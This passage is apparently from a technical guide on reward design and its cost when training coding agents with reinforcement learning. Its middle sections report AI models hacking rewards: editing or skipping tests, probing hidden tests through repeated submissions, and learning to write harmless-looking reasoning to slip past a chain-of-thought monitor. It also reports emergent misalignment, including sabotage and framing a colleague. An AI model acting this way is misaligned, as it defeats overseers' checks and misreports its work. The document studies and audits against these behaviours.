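A third kind of confidence reward uses the correct answer. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measures how probable the model considers the correct answer after each reasoning step, and rewards steps that raise this probability. In one mathematics problem, the step that introduced the decisive formula raised the log-probability by 4.83, making the correct answer about 125 times as likely. The researchers report faster training and better final scores than with the final reward alone. Since the method needs the correct answer, it belongs with the progress rewards and shares their weaknesses. One version rewards the share of steps that raise the probability, so nine tiny increases and one large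 drop would score 0.9.

Rewarding an agent for confidence without checking its answers is least useful when the agent always fails. If every rollout of the bug-fixing agent fails, its most common patch is wrong, and rewarding agreement among rollouts teaches the agent to submit that patch more often.

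## Finding out whether the reward can be earned without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the designer wanted. Every successful hack is a false pass, but many false passes are only measurement errors. If the bug-fixing agent tries to repair a function but overlooks a case that no hidden test covers, its pass is a measurement error. If the agent instead makes the tests report success whatever the code does, it is hacking the reward, and the same method also works on bugs it can't fix.

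When a wrong solution passes the tests by accident, the pass depends on the details of one bug, so reinforcing it teaches the agent little that it can reuse. A general exploit earns the reward almost every time, so training makes it more common. Accidental passes can lead to an exploit if the agent learns from them to skip the cases that tests rarely cover.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the bug-fixing agent's rollouts uses an exploit that always earns the reward, and the rest are honest attempts that succeed 5% of the time. Suppose also that each round of training doubles the odds that the agent uses the exploit, while the success rate of honest attempts stays at 5%.

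| Rounds of training | Rollouts that use the exploit | Mean reward | Real success rate | Exploits among rewarded rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 2% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.9% | 4.8% | 39% |
| 10 | 51% | 53% | 2.5% | 95% |
| 15 | 97% | 97% | 0.1% | 99.8% |

After five rounds, the agent fixes slightly fewer bugs than before, but the mean reward has risen from 5.1% to 7.9%, which looks like ordinary progress. The doubling is an assumption, and the real speed depends on the algorithm and its settings.

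*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) describes two exploits that one of OpenAI's most advanced models discovered while being trained on coding tasks. One ended the test run early and the other caused tests to be skipped. Each spread to nearly every training environment, and its rate fell quickly once the team fixed the flaw.

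### How often capable models exploit executed checks

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, to measure how readily models cheat. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, and had a language model change the tests to contradict the task description. One version changes a single expected value, for example from 2 to 3, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests but were instructed to leave them alone and to stop if they found a flawed one, so they could pass only by breaking their instructions.

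OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tests, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. Models cheated less on the single-file problems from LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of those with one wrong value. Some models mostly edited the tests. Others also wrote code that detected a test and returned the expected answer.

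The set-up had a large effect on these rates:

- With the loosest instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. The strictest wording reduced this to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording helped much less, reducing GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.
- Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, though agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not the other methods.
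- Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average rate from 33% to 38%.
- An option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

Because an agent with an impossible task has no honest way to pass, these percentages show how models behave when honest work fails, not how many rewards on ordinary tasks come from exploits. For an agent with a base success rate of 5%, honest work fails in 95% of rollouts.

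Models also cheat on tasks they could complete honestly. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, every run eventually included a hack. METR suggests hacking was more common on RE-Bench partly because agents could see the whole scoring function, but the tasks were also harder and the agents used different software.

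Telling o3 not to cheat barely changed its behaviour on one of these tasks. It planned a hack in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt presented the work as helping scientists with real research. After o3 planned one of its hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. A warning in the prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a secure check, although warnings had a large effect on GPT-5 in some of Zhong and colleagues' tests.

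By June 2026, cheating was common enough to make a capability measurement unreliable. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*). METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

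METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, though it doesn't publish the rate. In some runs, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Hiding the tests is therefore not enough if the agent can submit repeatedly and the feedback reveals what they contain. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges instances of cheating in its system card.

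None of these evaluations gave the models a training reward. As METR points out, the results are evidence of habits the models probably acquired earlier, in training environments that resemble the tests. A designer who starts from such a model should expect it to try exploits from the first round.

### Auditing the reward

#### Before training

The designer runs three simple agents on every task. The first submits without doing anything. The second returns the same value or stock sentence every time. The third tries to alter the checker, for example by editing the tests or the recorded result. All three must score zero. They can be short scripts, so running them takes little longer than running the checks.

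The do-nothing agent can expose faulty tests. Zhong and colleagues ran their altered SWE-bench tests against both an empty patch and the original fix, neither of which should have passed. At least one of them passed on 8.8% of the tasks with one wrong value in the tests and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests, and the researchers removed these tasks. The do-nothing agent would also expose the flaw in rewarding the share of tests passed. To check a model grader, the constant agent should submit blank and near-empty answers.

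Locking the test files does not fully protect the checker. OpenAI prevented its agents from changing the tests and the testing framework, but Baker and colleagues found that some agents changed other code that the tests depended on. A safer design copies only the agent's patch into a fresh environment with the original tests, and records the verdict outside the process that runs the agent's code. It also treats a missing or incomplete test report as a failure, so an agent gains nothing by ending the tests early.

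Scripts, like TEV's fourteen cheats, only try known exploits. To look for others, the designer can also instruct a strong model to earn the reward by any means except doing the task, and then read what it tried. This test has to run in an isolated environment, because a model looking for exploits may exploit more than the checker. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar test of containment, in which teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet from inside the training system.

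#### During training

At regular intervals, the designer reads the rollouts with the highest rewards. On RE-Bench, METR read the runs with unusually high scores. Where it found a hack, it read every other run on the same kind of task. This revealed far more hacks, because many attempts to hack had failed and earned no unusual score.

With a reward of 1 or 0, all successes tie for the highest score, so the designer needs another way to choose which rollouts to read. A random sample works well once an exploit starts to spread. In the example at the start of this section, a sample of ten rewarded rollouts has an 18% chance of including an exploit before training and a 99% chance after five rounds. Frequent small samples are therefore more useful than one large sample at the start. Successes on tasks that the agent had always failed are also worth reading.

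A language model can help choose which rollouts to read. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, Claude models recognized 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. The models sometimes accepted an agent's excuse, such as a claim that code contradicting the task preserved backward compatibility. METR compared a model monitor with its own reading of high-scoring runs on one set of rollouts. Of the five hacks the two methods found in total, the monitor missed one and the reading missed two.

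The designer also needs a measure of success that never enters the reward. Baker and colleagues built one for an experiment in which agents could edit the tests their reward depended on. To measure cheating, the researchers undid any changes to the tests and ran them again. A rollout that passed the first time and failed the second had cheated. The share of cheating rollouts rose steadily during training, which the reward alone would not have revealed. This measure misses other exploits, such as code that works only for the tested inputs.

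EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a testbed built on the same principle, which pairs coding problems with checkers that contain 26 kinds of exploitable flaw, plus one secure checker. A designer who lacks a fully secure checker can reserve a second, independently written set of hidden tests. If the reward keeps rising while the pass rate on the reserved tests stays flat, the designer should stop and read rollouts. Adding a few impossible tasks to the evaluation gives an even clearer signal, because any pass on them is wrong.

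When the audit finds an exploit, the designer repairs the checker and removes the affected rollouts. The designer may also want to return to a version of the model from before the exploit spread, because a model that has learned one exploit may be better at finding others even after the repair. In EleutherAI's experiments, training on some exploits made OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models better at others they had not trained on, whether or not the prompt asked them to hack. Qwen models got better at untrained exploits only when the prompt asked them to hack.

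#### After training

People then grade a random sample of the rewarded rollouts from the final model. If a share $q$ of all rewarded rollouts is bad, the chance of finding none in a sample of $n$ is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a check of 100 rollouts finds none that earned the reward without doing the task, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Finding one raises that limit to about 4.7%. Ruling out rates above 1% at the same confidence takes about 300 rollouts with no such case.

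The calculation assumes that the graders recognize every hack. If they notice only half, they could find none in a sample of 100 and the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. METR found some hacks easy to spot because the agent described its plan, but others required careful reading and knowledge of the task. Graders should therefore see the agent's commands and file changes as well as the result, and run its work themselves where they can.

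An average can also hide a task on which the agent always cheats. If 1 in 200 rewarded rollouts comes from such a task, a random sample of 100 will miss that task about 61% of the time. Reading at least one rewarded rollout from each type of task reduces this risk.

### Whether hacking affects other behaviour

An undetected exploit wastes training and may also make the model behave badly elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to hack their reward also misbehaved on unrelated tests, for example by engaging in sabotage and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

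*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the design and reports repeating it with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute. The models first learn that certain exploits exist, from their prompt or from training on synthetic documents such as invented news articles and research papers. They then train with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose checks are vulnerable to those exploits. Finally, the researchers test how the models behave in other situations. Anthropic used environments from its own production training, which makes its finding more relevant to real systems, but outsiders can't reproduce it exactly.

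Three remedies reduced the wider misalignment in Anthropic's study. The first was preventing the hacking, which is also the purpose of an audit. The second was safety training on more varied situations. The third was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that using the exploit is acceptable there, so that it does not learn to associate hacking with breaking rules. Inoculation prompting may protect the model's behaviour elsewhere, but the agent still learns to hack and the reward still fails to measure the task.

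The replication supports only part of the original result. Golechha and colleagues trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families with three exploits available. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to hack in most configurations. When training on about 70,000 synthetic documents replaced the prompt, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

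The wider misalignment was inconsistent. The four Olmo runs with synthetic documents showed misaligned behaviour in 5.7 to 12.8% of cases overall. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. Two runs of the same 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in random seed, framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. In one set-up that combined the documents with the prompt, the largest GPT-OSS model became less misaligned.

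The experimental design may also explain some of the effect. In two of the four models, training on the documents raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had found no such increase. A model may therefore learn more from the documents than that an exploit exists. Golechha and colleagues also had to correct the original tests, which sometimes counted gibberish or a misread question as misalignment. But they used smaller models and simpler environments than Anthropic, so their results don't refute the original finding. A designer has good reason to treat wider misalignment as a possible result of reward hacking, but not to expect it in every run where a model hacks the reward.

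### Whether graders should see the agent's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text often reveals a hack. Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, a weaker model, to monitor for the two widespread exploits in OpenAI's training run. It detected 60% of instances when given only the agent's actions and outputs, and 95% when also given the reasoning.

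Baker and colleagues also tried rewarding an agent only if it passed the tests and a monitor found no mention of cheating in its reasoning. They used a less advanced model, in the experiment where agents could edit the tests. The agent produced more honest solutions and cheated less than one trained without the monitor. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of this cheating because the agent had learned to write harmless-looking reasoning before changing the tests.

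Early in training, the penalty led to more honest solutions and no more cheating than before. A designer who could tell when the agent began to hide its intentions could stop at that point. Baker and colleagues could tell because they had a separate measure of cheating, but they recommend against putting strong pressure on the reasoning because most tasks have no complete measure.

The monitor saw only the agent's reasoning, so it was easy to fool. One that also saw the agent's actions would have caught the edited tests. The exploit was also simple enough to carry out without planning it in writing. The experiment shows that agents can learn to hide a hack, but it gives little evidence of how soon this would happen with complex exploits or a better monitor.

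The researchers also used the monitor as a filter after training. They sampled up to 32 solutions from an agent and kept the first one the monitor accepted. Midway through training, the agent that had never trained against the monitor often had all 32 rejected, but few of its accepted solutions were hacks. The agent that had trained against the monitor always got a solution accepted, and more and more of these were hacks.

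METR makes the same argument about penalties in general. Punishing every hack a monitor detects also rewards the hacks it misses, so METR prefers to use the monitor to find flaws in the checker and repair them. Baker and colleagues warn that even this creates slight pressure toward hidden exploits, because exploits that appear in the reasoning get repaired while hidden ones remain, though they had found no evidence of harm.

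OpenAI's training guidelines of September 2026 similarly recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They also recommend penalizing attempts to exploit the environment. The two recommendations are compatible if the grader judges only actions and results, but the agent can still learn hacks that such a grader misses.

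Developers have sometimes accidentally given some graders access to reasoning they were supposed to ignore. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines one such mistake at OpenAI, which affected up to 1.5% of rollouts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The review adds that Anthropic made the same mistake in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

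OpenAI found no measurable effect on its graders' scores and no clear change in how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. Redwood, an AI safety research group, says this removes about 80% of the concern it would otherwise have had. The remaining concern is that a very large training run might still teach a model to stop mentioning a harmful goal that it mentions only rarely. For example, if a model mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered its reward only then, this would happen in about 15 of every million rollouts overall, too few for OpenAI's measurements to detect.

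Redwood also cautions that rewards for a model's outputs and training on text from earlier models can change its reasoning, as direct grading can. The training algorithm may matter too. In a preliminary comparison of two runs, Golechha, Black and Bloom found that a model trained with a KL penalty hacked the reward and its reasoning did not match its actions, while the reasoning did match in the run without the penalty. CANOPY did better with such a penalty on AppWorld, so a designer may have to choose between better training results and reasoning that matches what the model does.

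This matters more when a developer relies heavily on reading the reasoning. Anthropic's risk report relies on it very little, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. But for the audit described here, the reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence. A designer who rewards single turns can still protect that evidence by showing the grader only the commands, their output and the resulting state, and sending the reasoning to a separate monitor whose verdict never affects the reward.

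## Working out what each reward costs

Auditing a reward takes people's time, which is only part of what the reward costs. The designer also has to build the environment and its checker, generate rollouts and score them. If each training step uses $T$ tasks and $n$ rollouts per task, one step costs

$$C_{\text{step}} = T\,n\,(c_{\text{rollout}} + c_{\text{score}}) + \frac{B}{S},$$

where $c_{\text{rollout}}$ is the cost of generating one rollout and learning from it, and $c_{\text{score}}$ is the cost of scoring it. $B$ is the one-off cost of building and auditing the environment and its checker, and $S$ is the number of training steps that share this cost. If five training runs use the same environment, $S$ includes the steps of all five.

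Training the bug-fixing agent at the scale of CANOPY's AppWorld run would take 90 steps, each with 32 rollouts on each of 90 tasks. That is 2,880 rollouts per step, so every extra cent per rollout would add about 29 US dollars per step and 2,600 dollars over the run.

### Generating rollouts

Pu and colleagues report that CANOPY's AppWorld run used 64 GPUs for 42 hours, or about 2,690 GPU-hours, including the updates to the model. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, which the later examples also use, the run cost about $5,400, or $60 per step and 2 cents per rollout.

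These rollouts were cheap because the model was small and the average rollout, including its prompt, was only about 13,400 tokens long. Other estimates are far higher. A post on Redwood Research's blog guesses 10 cents to 1 dollar for a long software-engineering rollout, and a reader replied that this seemed too low by a factor of 10 to 100. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates 7.50 dollars by multiplying 500,000 tokens, its forecast of a rollout's length in 2026, by the 2025 price of Grok 4 output, 15 dollars per million tokens. A developer could have earned that price by selling the same compute, so the estimate probably exceeds the cost of running the model.

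A coding agent's rollout also needs a container. Pu and colleagues gave each software-repair rollout two processor cores and 6 GB of memory. One of their training steps has 1,024 rollouts, which would need 2,048 cores and about 6 TB of memory if they all ran at once.

A rollout's container time depends on the task. Hu and colleagues found that rollouts by Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google model, averaged 2.4 minutes on SWE-Smith, a large set of bug-fixing tasks, and 14.8 minutes on TEV's tasks. At an assumed 5 cents per core-hour, a two-core container costs 0.4 cents for the shorter rollout and 2.5 cents for the longer one.

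Container overhead matters more in reinforcement learning than in a benchmark because every rollout needs a container. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) describes attempts to reduce this overhead. SWE-MiniSandbox, for example, replaces each task's container with lighter operating-system isolation and prepares the environments in advance.

### Scoring rollouts

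An execution check only adds a test run in a container that already exists. One minute of tests on two cores costs less than 0.2 cents at the same assumed price, but GPUs left idle during the tests can cost more. If slow tests idle 64 GPUs for ten minutes in every step, that adds 21 dollars per step, more than a third of the cost of the step's rollouts. Generating new rollouts while the tests run avoids most of this cost.

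The cost of a model grader depends mostly on how often it grades. Grading only the end of each rollout takes 2,880 calls per step, while grading each of 40 turns takes 115,200. Yang, Wu and colleagues paid a little over one cent per call when GPT-4.1 graded their web sessions. At that price, grading only the end costs $36 per step. Grading every turn costs about $1,450, which is 24 times the cost of generating the rollouts.

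The number of calls is only a rough guide, because a grader also has to read the rollout. In Zhang's software-engineering example, a rollout has 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, or about 2,000 tokens per turn. A grader that judges every turn reads 2,000 tokens after the first turn, 4,000 after the second and all 131,000 after the last. In total it reads

$$131{,}000 \times \frac{64+1}{2} \approx 4.26 \text{ million tokens}.$$

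Caching reduces the cost of this repetition. The provider stores text the model has already processed and charges less when the same text is sent again. The table assumes $1 per million input tokens and a tenth of that for cached tokens. It leaves out the cost of the grader's output. Prices vary widely between models, so a designer should substitute current ones.

| How the grader reads the 64-turn rollout | Input tokens | Cost (dollars) |
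|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 131,000 | 0.13 |
| After every turn, without caching | 4.26 million | 4.26 |
| After every turn, with caching | 4.26 million, 97% of them cached | 0.54 |

Such a high share of cached tokens is realistic. In *WebAnything* (2026), which used language models to build and check websites for training agents, about 95% of the 11.2 billion recorded input tokens came from a cache. The designer can also give the grader the whole rollout once and have it score every turn. This costs little more than a single grade, but the rollout's outcome may then influence the scores for early turns.

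Monte Carlo labels, which come from the agent's own continuations, take far more compute. Running eight continuations after every turn of a 64-turn rollout takes as many turns as about 252 more rollouts, because the average continuation covers about half the task. For a 40-turn rollout, it takes as many as 156 more. Labelling all 2,880 rollouts in one training step, at 40 turns each, would therefore take as many turns as about 449,000 rollouts, which is more than the 259,200 in the entire CANOPY run. In practice, a designer would label a sample and train a process reward model on it, so most of the compute would be spent only once.

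### Building the environment and its checker

Automated construction is the cheapest way to get coding environments in bulk. *daVinci-Env* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents to turn GitHub pull requests into containers with tests. It processed about 572,000 pull requests and produced 45,320 working environments for $891,000, or about $20 per environment.

Many of these environments were unsolvable or too easy. The researchers spent another 576,000 dollars collecting attempts at the tasks and selecting those of suitable difficulty, which left about 9,000 environments. The whole project cost 163 dollars per remaining environment, eight times the initial figure. That overstates the cost of the environments alone, because some of the money also paid for 13,000 example rollouts that other models could imitate, but an environment worth training on still clearly cost more than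 20 dollars.

Other published figures for automated construction are also incomplete. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines existing environments into new ones and reports about 4,000 tokens per candidate task, or 6 cents even at 15 dollars per million tokens. This excludes the work of turning each candidate into a finished task and deciding whether to accept it. *WebAnything* records 221 dollars in model costs for 84 websites, about 2.60 dollars each, and over a third of the total went to an independent verifier. The total excludes the cost of running the browsers and any calls without a recorded price. The project's records list only 59 of 85 sites as having passed.

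AI companies also buy environments, at far higher prices. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip and AI industries, reports that a website replica often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. In interviews for the research organization Epoch AI around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain spoke to 18 people at AI developers and companies that build environments. Most prices they heard were between $200 and $2,000 per task, with $20,000 possible but rare. A good replica of a complex product such as Slack, a workplace messaging app, cost around $300,000. Exclusive rights multiplied the price by four or five.

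Some of these figures come from sellers, but the interviews suggest what buyers are paying for. One researcher complained that many cheap website replicas are too buggy to be useful, and a founder said that testing a grader against reward hacking takes many rounds of revision.

The cost per task depends on how many tasks share an environment. Barber and Denain note that one application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one. A $20,000 website shared by 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each. Tasks also become less useful as the agent improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the agent passes it about 70% of the time, which spreads the task's cost over fewer training steps.

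For the bug-fixing agent, 90 tasks at 200 to 2,000 dollars each would cost 18,000 to 180,000 dollars. Spread over a single 90-step run, that is 200 to 2,000 dollars per step, much more than the 60 dollars for rollouts. So a small team has good reason to use free environments, as Pu and colleagues did, or to reuse the ones it buys.

#### Paying people to write rubrics and label steps

Expert time has become expensive. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters in October 2026 were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour to train models, some physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120. Developers that hire through an intermediary pay more. Mercor, one of the largest intermediaries, passes about two thirds of its revenue on to its experts, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and reported in Chinese by 茄子 (2026) in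 *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. At that rate, an engineer who earns $120 an hour costs the developer about $180.

These rates make it possible to price the work that earlier sections called for, given an assumption about how long it takes:

- If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge a finished rollout, labelling 600 failures to validate a strict grader costs about 18,000 dollars.
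- If a lawyer needs an hour to write a rubric, 1,000 rubrics cost about 600,000 dollars, which explains the interest in rubrics written by models.
- If an engineer needs a minute to judge a turn, labelling every turn of a 40-turn rollout costs 120 dollars, or 3 dollars per turn.

The price of a rollout determines whether step labels are cheaper from people or from Monte Carlo continuations. With eight continuations after every turn, a label costs about 8 cents if a rollout costs 2 cents, far less than a label from an engineer. If a rollout costs 1 dollar, the label costs 3.90 dollars, slightly more than an engineer's.

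### The five rewards compared

The table uses the prices and assumptions above. The five kinds of reward overlap, so a designer who wants a dense, model-graded reward pays both costs.

| Reward | Fixed cost | Cost per rollout | What drives the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Only the checker or grader | One verdict | Rollouts wasted in groups that all fail |
| Dense | Defining checkpoints, or labelling steps at about 3 dollars each | Under 7 cents for a minute of tests after each of 40 turns; about 50 cents for 40 grader calls | Number of turns and length of the history |
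| Intrinsic | Trial runs to set the bonus, up to 5,400 dollars each | Almost nothing for counts; a small extra network for RND | Number of settings to try |
| Model-graded | Rubrics, and about 18,000 dollars to label 600 failures | About 1 cent for a short rollout; 13 cents for 131,000 tokens | Length of the rollout and price of the grader |
| Execution-checked | About 20 to 160 dollars per machine-built coding environment; 200 to 2,000 dollars per bought task | Under 0.2 cents for a minute of tests | Number of tasks, and the share that survives quality checks |

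Intrinsic rewards can be expensive to tune, even though they look almost free, because a novelty bonus can be very sensitive to its weight, as the CovGPO results showed. Testing four weights in full runs at CANOPY's scale would cost about 21,500 dollars, more than many designers would spend on defining checkpoints.

### When a more expensive reward saves money

A dense reward costs more per rollout, but it can make use of groups in which every rollout fails. Let $q$ be the share of groups that are informative under a sparse reward with negligible scoring costs. Getting one informative group then costs $n\,c_{\text{rollout}}/q$ on average. If a dense reward makes every group informative and adds $s$ to the cost of scoring each rollout, an informative group costs $n\,(c_{\text{rollout}} + s)$. The dense reward is therefore cheaper when

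$$s < c_{\text{rollout}}\left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right).$$

The table shows the largest extra scoring cost that pays for itself with groups of eight.

| Base success rate (p) | As a multiple of the rollout cost | If a rollout costs 2 cents | If a rollout costs 1 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 cents | 20 cents |
| 5% | 2.0 | 4 cents | 1.97 dollars |
| 1% | 11.9 | 24 cents | 11.90 dollars |

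Suppose a model grader scores each of a rollout's 40 turns, for a total of 50 cents. If a rollout costs 2 cents, grading is too expensive at all three success rates, and the designer should generate more rollouts instead. If a rollout costs 1 dollar, grading is worth the money at success rates of 5% and 1% but not at 20%. Counting the tests that pass costs almost nothing extra, so the designer only needs to decide whether that count measures progress. Monte Carlo labels for every rollout would be worth the money only at success rates below about 0.08%, where nearly all the labels would be zero.

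The calculation favours dense rewards because it counts all informative groups as equally useful. If a group ranked by partial progress teaches the agent only half as much as one with a real success, the limit at a 5% success rate falls from 2.0 to about 0.5 times the rollout cost. If the progress score is misleading, the extra groups harm training even if the score costs nothing to compute.

The benefit also shrinks as the agent improves. In CANOPY's AppWorld run, step scores could have made failed groups useful for training only during the first ten or so of the 90 training steps. A designer who uses step scores at the start can drop them once the agent succeeds in about a fifth of its rollouts.

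The cost of building a reward can also cancel the savings from using it. TEV's progress reward cut the GPU time per training step from 16.7 to 9.0 hours, which saves about 15 dollars per step at the assumed price. If an engineer spent 40 hours defining and testing the checkpoints, at a cost of 7,200 dollars, it would take about 470 steps to recover that cost. However, comparing costs per step understates the benefit of TEV's reward, because the sparse reward brought no improvement in that experiment.

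Saving money on the checker can waste the compute used for training. Hu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write verifiers using only what the agent could see, without access to the correct result. Training then discarded 88% of the sampled groups, and each step took 22.3 GPU-hours. The trained model scored 0.24, no better than the untrained model's 0.25. When GPT-5.6 Sol generated the entire task, including the prompt, each step took only 11.8 GPU-hours, but the trained model scored 0.23.

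Erdil and colleagues use a similar argument to defend expensive tasks. At their figure of 7.50 dollars per rollout, one pass over a task with a group of 64 rollouts costs 480 dollars in compute, or 2,400 dollars if five training runs use the task. Spending only 100 dollars on the task would then risk wasting much more on compute. Their company, Mechanize, builds such environments, so it benefits if customers accept this argument. They also predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task, but most prices Barber and Denain heard a few months later were lower.

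The argument holds when compute is the larger expense, which depends on the scale of training. CANOPY ran 2,880 rollouts on each AppWorld task, which cost about 60 dollars per task. At that scale, a 2,000-dollar task would have to be exceptionally good to be worth buying, while repairing a faulty test in a free task might take an engineer less than an hour.

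## Comparing candidate rewards in a pilot run and combining them

A designer has to try a few candidate rewards on the actual task to find out which one the agent learns most from. Cost estimates can rule out some candidates, but they don't measure how much the agent learns, and published comparisons contradict one another.

### Screening candidates on saved rollouts

The designer can do part of the comparison without training, by collecting a few hundred rollouts from the untrained agent and scoring the same set with every candidate reward. This shows how many groups of rollouts get differing scores from each reward, whether real successes outscore failures, and which failures score highest.

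Those high-scoring failures are worth reading. If they are patches that fix the reported case but miss a related one, the progress score is probably rewarding useful progress. If they are rollouts that changed nothing, as can happen when the reward is the share of all tests passed, the designer can drop the candidate immediately. But screening can't show which reward will work best in training, because the agent's behaviour changes once it trains on a reward.

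### Rules for a fair pilot

Every candidate should get the same number of rollouts, or the same compute, rather than the same number of training steps. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, a step with the sparse reward took almost twice the GPU time of a step with the progress reward. In Pu and colleagues' test of smaller groups, a step contained a quarter of the usual rollouts. If scoring is expensive, the designer should compare candidates at equal total cost. For example, if a rollout costs 1 dollar and grading it turn by turn adds 50 cents, the graded candidate gets two thirds as many rollouts as the sparse one.

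Every candidate reward also needs the same amount of tuning. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a small model with PPO on one set of TextWorld tasks. They kept the reward fixed and varied settings such as the learning rate and sampling temperature. Among the eight best combinations, the success rate after 30 passes through the data ranged from 43% to 90%. That range is wider than most published differences between rewards, so a designer who tunes only the favoured candidate learns little about the reward.

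Shortening rollouts to save money can make every reward look useless. On SWE-Gym, GRPO training left the score of Wang and Ammanabrolu's agent at 3% when it could make only 10 tool calls. With 40 calls and a larger text limit, training raised its score from 4% to 22%.

Short training runs can mislead too. CANOPY learned at nearly the same pace with and without its KL penalty for the first half of training. After about step 70 of 90, the version without the penalty stopped improving, and it finished at 81.6% on the development tasks, compared with 87.3% for the version with it. The entropy of the version without the penalty, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, had collapsed. The training reward was of little use in detecting such problems, since it ended above 0.93 in all seven variants Pu and colleagues trained, although the variants' test scores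 ranged from 62% to 80%. A pilot should therefore track entropy as well as success.

Repeating runs with different random seeds shows how much results vary by chance. Suppose final success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across seeds. With three runs per reward, the average success rates of two rewards have to differ by about 7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With five runs each, a little over 4 points is enough.

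The pilot must compare candidates on a measure of success that none of them uses as a reward. If one candidate rewards the share of tests passed, the pilot should count complete fixes, preferably checked with tests not used in training. If a model grader supplies the reward, people or a stronger grader should judge the results.

A run with random rewards is a useful control. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded each answer with a random number between 0 and 1. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, improved after training this way on 100 mathematics prompts. With 10,000 varied prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics benchmark and got worse on another. OLMo 3, which lacks the same strength in mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32% on school arithmetic after training with random rewards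 on 100 mathematics prompts. A pilot on a few similar tasks resembles Qwen's 100-prompt run, so a meaningless reward may appear to work there too.

### Wang and Ammanabrolu's reward experiments

Wang and Ammanabrolu compared rewards in two environments. In TextWorld, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 3,000 games at three reward densities and tested it on 100 other games. They used PPO and RLOO, which has no critic and instead compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others.

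| Reward | Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | – | 29% | 29% |
| Sparse | 10.22 | 41% | 35% |
| Denser | 2.89 | 29% | 55% |
| Densest | 1.17 | 58% | 55% |

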